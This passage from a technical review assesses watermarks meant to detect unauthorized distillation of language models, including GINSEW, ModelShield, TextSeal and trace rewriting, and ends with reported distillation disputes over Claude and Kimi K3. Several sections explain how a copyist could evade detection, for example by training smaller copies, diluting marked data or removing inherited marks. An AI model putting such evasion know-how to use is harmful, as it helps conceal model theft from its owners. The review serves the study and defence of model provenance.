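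Another experiment is evidence against it. The standard copy had six layers for reading the input and six for writing the answer. Copies with four of each were just as easy to catch, as were copies that started from BART or mBART, models already trained on large amounts of text. For copies with two of each, mAP fell to 64.4% on IWSLT14 and 53.7% on ROCStories, not far above a random ranking. Copies with a different design, ConvS2S, scored 84.2% and 92.1%.

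Zhao and colleagues suggest that the smaller models have too few parameters to learn the hidden signal. But the two-layer copies still translated well, scoring 33.2 BLEU against 34.2 for the standard copy. A copyist who knew this could train a two-layer model, lose one BLEU point, save on computing costs and have a fair chance of going undetected. The paper therefore goes too far in claiming that GINSEW protects a model whatever the copy's design.

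Detection also depends on the strength of the mark, ε. Zhao and colleagues found it hard to see a clear peak with ε below 0.1, and they chose 0.2 as a compromise with quality. A copyist can also avoid detection by mixing enough unwatermarked text into the training data. GINSEW worked well when at least half of the copy's training data carried the watermark, and Zhao and colleagues list smaller shares among its limitations. The 2021 synonym method needed only 10% in its own tests, so it seems to tolerate dilution better, as long as nobody randomizes the synonyms.

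### How often would it accuse an innocent model?

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the mAP of 100% that the false-positive rate is zero. It was zero for those 30 models, but the same calculation as for DRW rules out only rates above roughly 10% with 95% confidence. The calculation also assumes that the 30 models are independent samples of those an owner might accuse, though they all learned from the same data.

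None of the 30 models had learned from another model's answers, either, so GINSEW's experiments lack a control that DRW's had. An innocent competitor may well have trained on text from some other model, either with permission or because the model was open. There is no obvious reason for such a competitor's model to show a wave at the secret frequency, but this would be easy to check, and leaving it unchecked could be a problem in court.

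The CATER paper warns that owners could use its method to sue innocent services, and suggests that judges require the probability of a chance match to be below 10⁻⁶. Several of the paper's own copied models would fail that test, since their probabilities are reported only as below 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵. Zhao and colleagues chose GINSEW's threshold of 5 by looking at the scores, so it has no such probability. An owner could estimate one by scoring the same answers with many random keys and random splits of the vocabulary, as with DRW.

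Zhao and colleagues also assume that the copyist extracts the model once and never updates the copy. Anyone building a product would normally keep training the copy on other data, and the experiments don't show how much of the wave would remain after that.

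## Would these watermarks catch someone distilling a large language model today?

The watermarks that Zhao and colleagues published probably wouldn't catch someone distilling a large language model today. Two groups have tested one of them, GINSEW, on larger, more recent models. One group almost never detected the watermark in a copied model. The other did detect it, but the watermark had ruined the victim model's writing. Newer watermarks do much better, though tests of them still leave out some of what commercial copyists do.

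In the experiments of 2022 and 2023, the copies were small, learned one task and mostly trained on marked answers alone. Someone copying a model today usually starts from a strong pretrained model and mixes data from many sources, which dilutes any mark. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese developer SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, while Zhipu and Xiaomi also had Claude grade answers. A student that learns only from grades never sees the teacher's text, so it can't pick up a watermark from that text. DRW marks labels and might suit that case better, but Zhao and colleagues tested it only on students trained to reproduce the labels.

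### GINSEW on larger models

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), Ma, Yeoh and colleagues compared GINSEW with four other watermarks. Their teacher model had 7 billion parameters and wrote out its reasoning before answering. Three pretrained student models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, learned from its solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then looked for the watermark in each student's answers to 5 or 20 questions, repeating the test 100 times with different questions.

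The table shows how often each test, using 20 questions, flagged the largest student and how often it flagged a model that had not learned from the teacher. VIA and trace rewriting both plant a secret phrase in the teacher's solutions.

| Watermark | Teacher's accuracy | Copy flagged | Innocent model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | – | – |
| 2021 synonym method | 88.8% | 100% | 100% |
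| GINSEW | 69.0% | 6% | 16% |
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green lists | 71.2% | 0% | 0% |
| VIA | 88.8% | 100% | 2% |
| Trace rewriting | 91.0% | 100% | 2% |

GINSEW flagged the model that wasn't distilled from the teacher more often than the one that was, so it was useless for detecting distillation in this test. It also lowered the teacher's accuracy by nearly 20 points.

Twenty questions make a harsh test for GINSEW, however, because they give at most 20 positions on its wave. Chat software also often puts the same opening words before every question, which may be another problem. If GINSEW takes its second token from those words, every answer gets the same shift and there is no wave to find. Ma and colleagues list the watermark level and frequency they used, but not which token. An owner could avoid the problem by taking the token only from the customer's own words.

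In *ModelShield*, Pang, Qi and colleagues (2024) found GINSEW's mark when the victim was InternLM, a model with 22 billion parameters. They report a p-value of 7 × 10⁻⁷, meaning an innocent model would produce a signal that strong less than once in a million tests. GINSEW doesn't produce p-values, so they must have added their own statistical test.

The watermarked text was very low quality. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, was 298, compared with 3 to 7 for the other four methods in the comparison. Its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference answer, was 0.08, while the others scored between 0.17 and 0.35.

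The extra probability that GINSEW gives to unlikely words probably explains the damage. At a watermark level of 0.2, a model that is nearly certain of every token but samples at random would pick about 43 tokens from the wrong group in a 300-token solution, and each one can cause errors in the next sentence. Zhao and colleagues avoided most of this damage by using beam search on short texts. A lower watermark level would do less damage but make the watermark harder to detect.

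Pang and colleagues also object that GINSEW needs access to the victim model's token probabilities. A business that builds its product on someone else's API therefore can't use it, and Pang's team couldn't test it on ChatGPT for the same reason. This limitation hardly matters to OpenAI or Anthropic, which control every step of generation and are the most likely victims. The team's complaint that GINSEW distorts those probabilities is much more serious, and both sets of results support it.

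### Asking the model to mark its own text

ModelShield adds an instruction to the customer's question, such as "Use some special words as watermarks in your generated text." The model picks the words and lists them in its answer. The owner removes the list, stores it and sends the rest of the answer to the customer.

To test a suspect model, the owner asks it the questions that the suspected copyist once sent. The owner scores each answer by the share of its length made up of the words stored for that question, then checks whether the average score of the top 1% of answers (at least 100) is significantly above 0.11, a threshold set just above the scores of human writing.

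Pang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, LLaMA 2 and Mistral on 4,000 watermarked ChatGPT answers from each of two datasets. The test detected all of these copies, with p-values below 10⁻⁹. It still detected copying at the usual 5% significance level when only a tenth of the training data was watermarked, a smaller share than GINSEW was designed to handle. In the InternLM comparison, ModelShield's p-value was 2 × 10⁻¹³ and its text had the lowest perplexity of the five methods.

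The threshold is a weak point because it comes from human writing, and an innocent chatbot may share more of ChatGPT's favorite words than people do. Pang and colleagues' second test deals with this by comparing the suspect with a model trained on unmarked ChatGPT answers. It also separated copies from innocent models, but the owner has to know which pretrained model the suspect started from, and a rival may not disclose that.

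### Text watermarks that students inherit

Research published in 2024 showed that ordinary text watermarks can also survive distillation, though they weren't designed to. Chenchen Gu and colleagues found that a student model can learn to write watermarked text by imitating a watermarked teacher. Tom Sander and colleagues called a watermark radioactive if it leaves a detectable trace in a model trained on marked text, and developed tests for that trace. An owner could then use one watermark both to recognize AI-written text and to look for copies of their model. In 2025, Leyi Pan and colleagues found that inherited watermarks can be removed.

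*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark from Meta that serves both purposes and avoids GINSEW's distortion. The watermark builds on Gumbel-max, which replaces the model's random draw with one that only the owner can reproduce. Gumbel-max uses a secret key and the three preceding tokens to assign each candidate token a random-looking number between 0 and 1. It raises each number to the power of 1 divided by the token's probability, then picks the token with the highest result.

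Suppose "weather" has probability 0.8 and secret number 0.5, while "climate" has probability 0.2 and secret number 0.9. "Weather" gets 0.5^(1/0.8), or 0.42, and "climate" gets 0.9^(1/0.2), or 0.59, so the model writes "climate". If the secret number for "climate" had been 0.8, its result would have been 0.33 and the model would have written "weather". Averaged over all possible keys, the model picks "weather" exactly 80% of the time, just as it would without a watermark. But the chosen tokens tend to have high secret numbers, which the owner can check for.

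With a single key, the same question always gets the same answer. TextSeal therefore has two keys and, by default, uses the second for a random tenth of the tokens.

Customers seem to lose very little from the watermark. In 6,000 blind comparisons across five languages, people preferred the watermarked answer 643 times and the unwatermarked one 620 times, and the rest were ties. Average accuracy on 12 benchmarks was 70.6% both with and without the watermark. Scores on the coding benchmarks were about two points lower with it, mostly because of small omissions such as a missing import line, and Sander and colleagues attribute the difference to chance.

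For the distillation test, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved mathematics problems with TextSeal switched on. The student was Qwen2.5-3B, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers removed faulty solutions and problems that the student could already solve, then trained it on the remaining 2,352 solutions. Its GSM8K score rose from 64.5% to 79.9%, while a student trained on unmarked solutions reached 75.5%.

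The researchers then fed the training solutions back into the student one token at a time and recorded its top prediction for each next token. If the student had learned the watermark, its predictions should favor tokens with high secret numbers. They did, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁰. In the same experiment, a student also learned SynthID, the watermark Google uses in Gemini.

This seems to contradict the table above, where the green-list watermark left no trace in the largest student. Pang and colleagues found no trace of it either. But Ma and colleagues examined at most 20 fresh answers, whereas Sander and colleagues scored between 1.4 and 2.2 million predictions at places where the student had seen the watermark in training. Both kinds of watermark depend on the preceding tokens, so a student may show the bias only after phrases it saw in training, and fresh answers may rarely contain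 those phrases.

The sensitive test therefore needs the text that the student trained on and the student's prediction at every position. An owner has logs of its own answers and can run the test without anyone's permission if the suspect model's weights are public. If the model is closed, the owner has much the same trouble getting those predictions as it would getting the probabilities that GINSEW's detector needs. The experiment also trained the student only on marked solutions from a single teacher, so it doesn't show how much of the signal would remain if a commercial developer mixed them with other training data.

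### What a p-value adds

Unlike GINSEW's P_snr threshold, a p-value threshold has a known error rate, so the owner can decide in advance how much risk of a false accusation to accept.

The Gumbel-max detector calculates its p-value from the secret numbers that the key assigns to the chosen tokens. In text written without the key, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The detector converts each number *R* into −ln(1 − *R*), which averages 1 in such text, and adds up the results. For 100 unmarked tokens, the total follows a known curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, so a total of 150 has a p-value of about 6 in a million. TextSeal adjusts the curve for its second key and gives more weight to tokens chosen where several were likely. Sander and colleagues checked the text detector on a million Wikipedia passages and found no more false alarms than the p-values imply.

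A small p-value still isn't the probability that the suspect is innocent. In *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) imagine screening a million documents, 1,000 of them watermarked, with a detector that catches 90% of marked texts and flags 0.1% of the others. The detector would flag 900 marked documents and 999 unmarked ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. An owner who tests every new model on the market needs a stricter threshold than one who tests a single model after finding suspicious account activity.

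The 10⁻¹¹⁰ figure shouldn't be taken literally either. Phan and colleagues note that pooling many weak signals works only if the signals are sufficiently independent. Sander and colleagues removed repeated predictions for this reason, but no experiment could confirm an error rate that small. The result is still overwhelming evidence that the student model learned from watermarked text. It does not show how the developer got that text, which could have come from the API, a data vendor or a public website.

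### Rewriting the teacher's reasoning

Ma and colleagues propose trace rewriting, in which a second language model rewrites the teacher's reasoning trace, the working it writes out before its final answer. The second model also hides a made-up equation, such as "x137 = 666", in 10% of the solutions. To test a suspect model, the owner enters "x137 =" and checks whether the model completes it with 666. A model that wasn't trained on the rewritten traces would have no particular tendency to give that number.

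Five questions were enough to catch the largest student every time. For the 3-billion-parameter student, the detection rate was 55% after five questions and 99% after 20. VIA, which plants the same phrase without rewriting the rest of the solution, matched trace rewriting on the largest student after 20 questions but reached only 52% on the 3-billion-parameter one. Much of the success may therefore come from the secret phrase itself. The mark also survived three attempts to remove it, but the researchers assumed that the copyist didn't know the phrase. A strange equation in every tenth solution might not stay secret for long, and honest customers would see it too.

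The same technique can make the traces less useful for training, which comes closer to preventing distillation, something Zhao and colleagues thought impossible. To do this, the second model restates the reasoning in dense technical language but keeps the final answer. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 57.7% on GSM8K after training on the original traces and 8.6% after training on the rewritten ones. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 points.

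That gain came from using a 120-billion-parameter rewriter, which corrected some of the 7-billion-parameter teacher's mistakes. The owner of a leading model has no stronger model to use as a rewriter. When the rewriter was the same size as the teacher, the teacher's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 88.1% and the student still reached 30.2%. The owner also has to pay to generate every trace and then rewrite it.

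Hiding the reasoning altogether may work just as well. The same student scored only 5.2% when Ma and colleagues trained it on final answers alone. Anthropic instead shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning, partly to make stolen transcripts less useful.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). One of the three was Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. TechInformed reported that the exchanges went through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and that none of the companies had responded publicly.

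The argument grew in July over Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). China rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

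Anthropic gave a more detailed account in September, attributing over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. In one ten-day period, it says, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, presented Claude's answers to those customers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges to train its models. Most of the requests went to Claude Opus. Anthropic doesn't mention K3, and the only company it names as having targeted Fable is Zhipu, so its account doesn't confirm Kratsios's allegation. At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

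The evidence that Anthropic describes consists of account records and traffic patterns, not watermarks. This evidence can show who collected Claude's answers, but not which model later learned from them. A radioactive watermark could help identify that model. Anthropic would have to look for it in K3's weights rather than in the answers from Moonshot's API, because a mark in those answers might only mean that Claude had written them.
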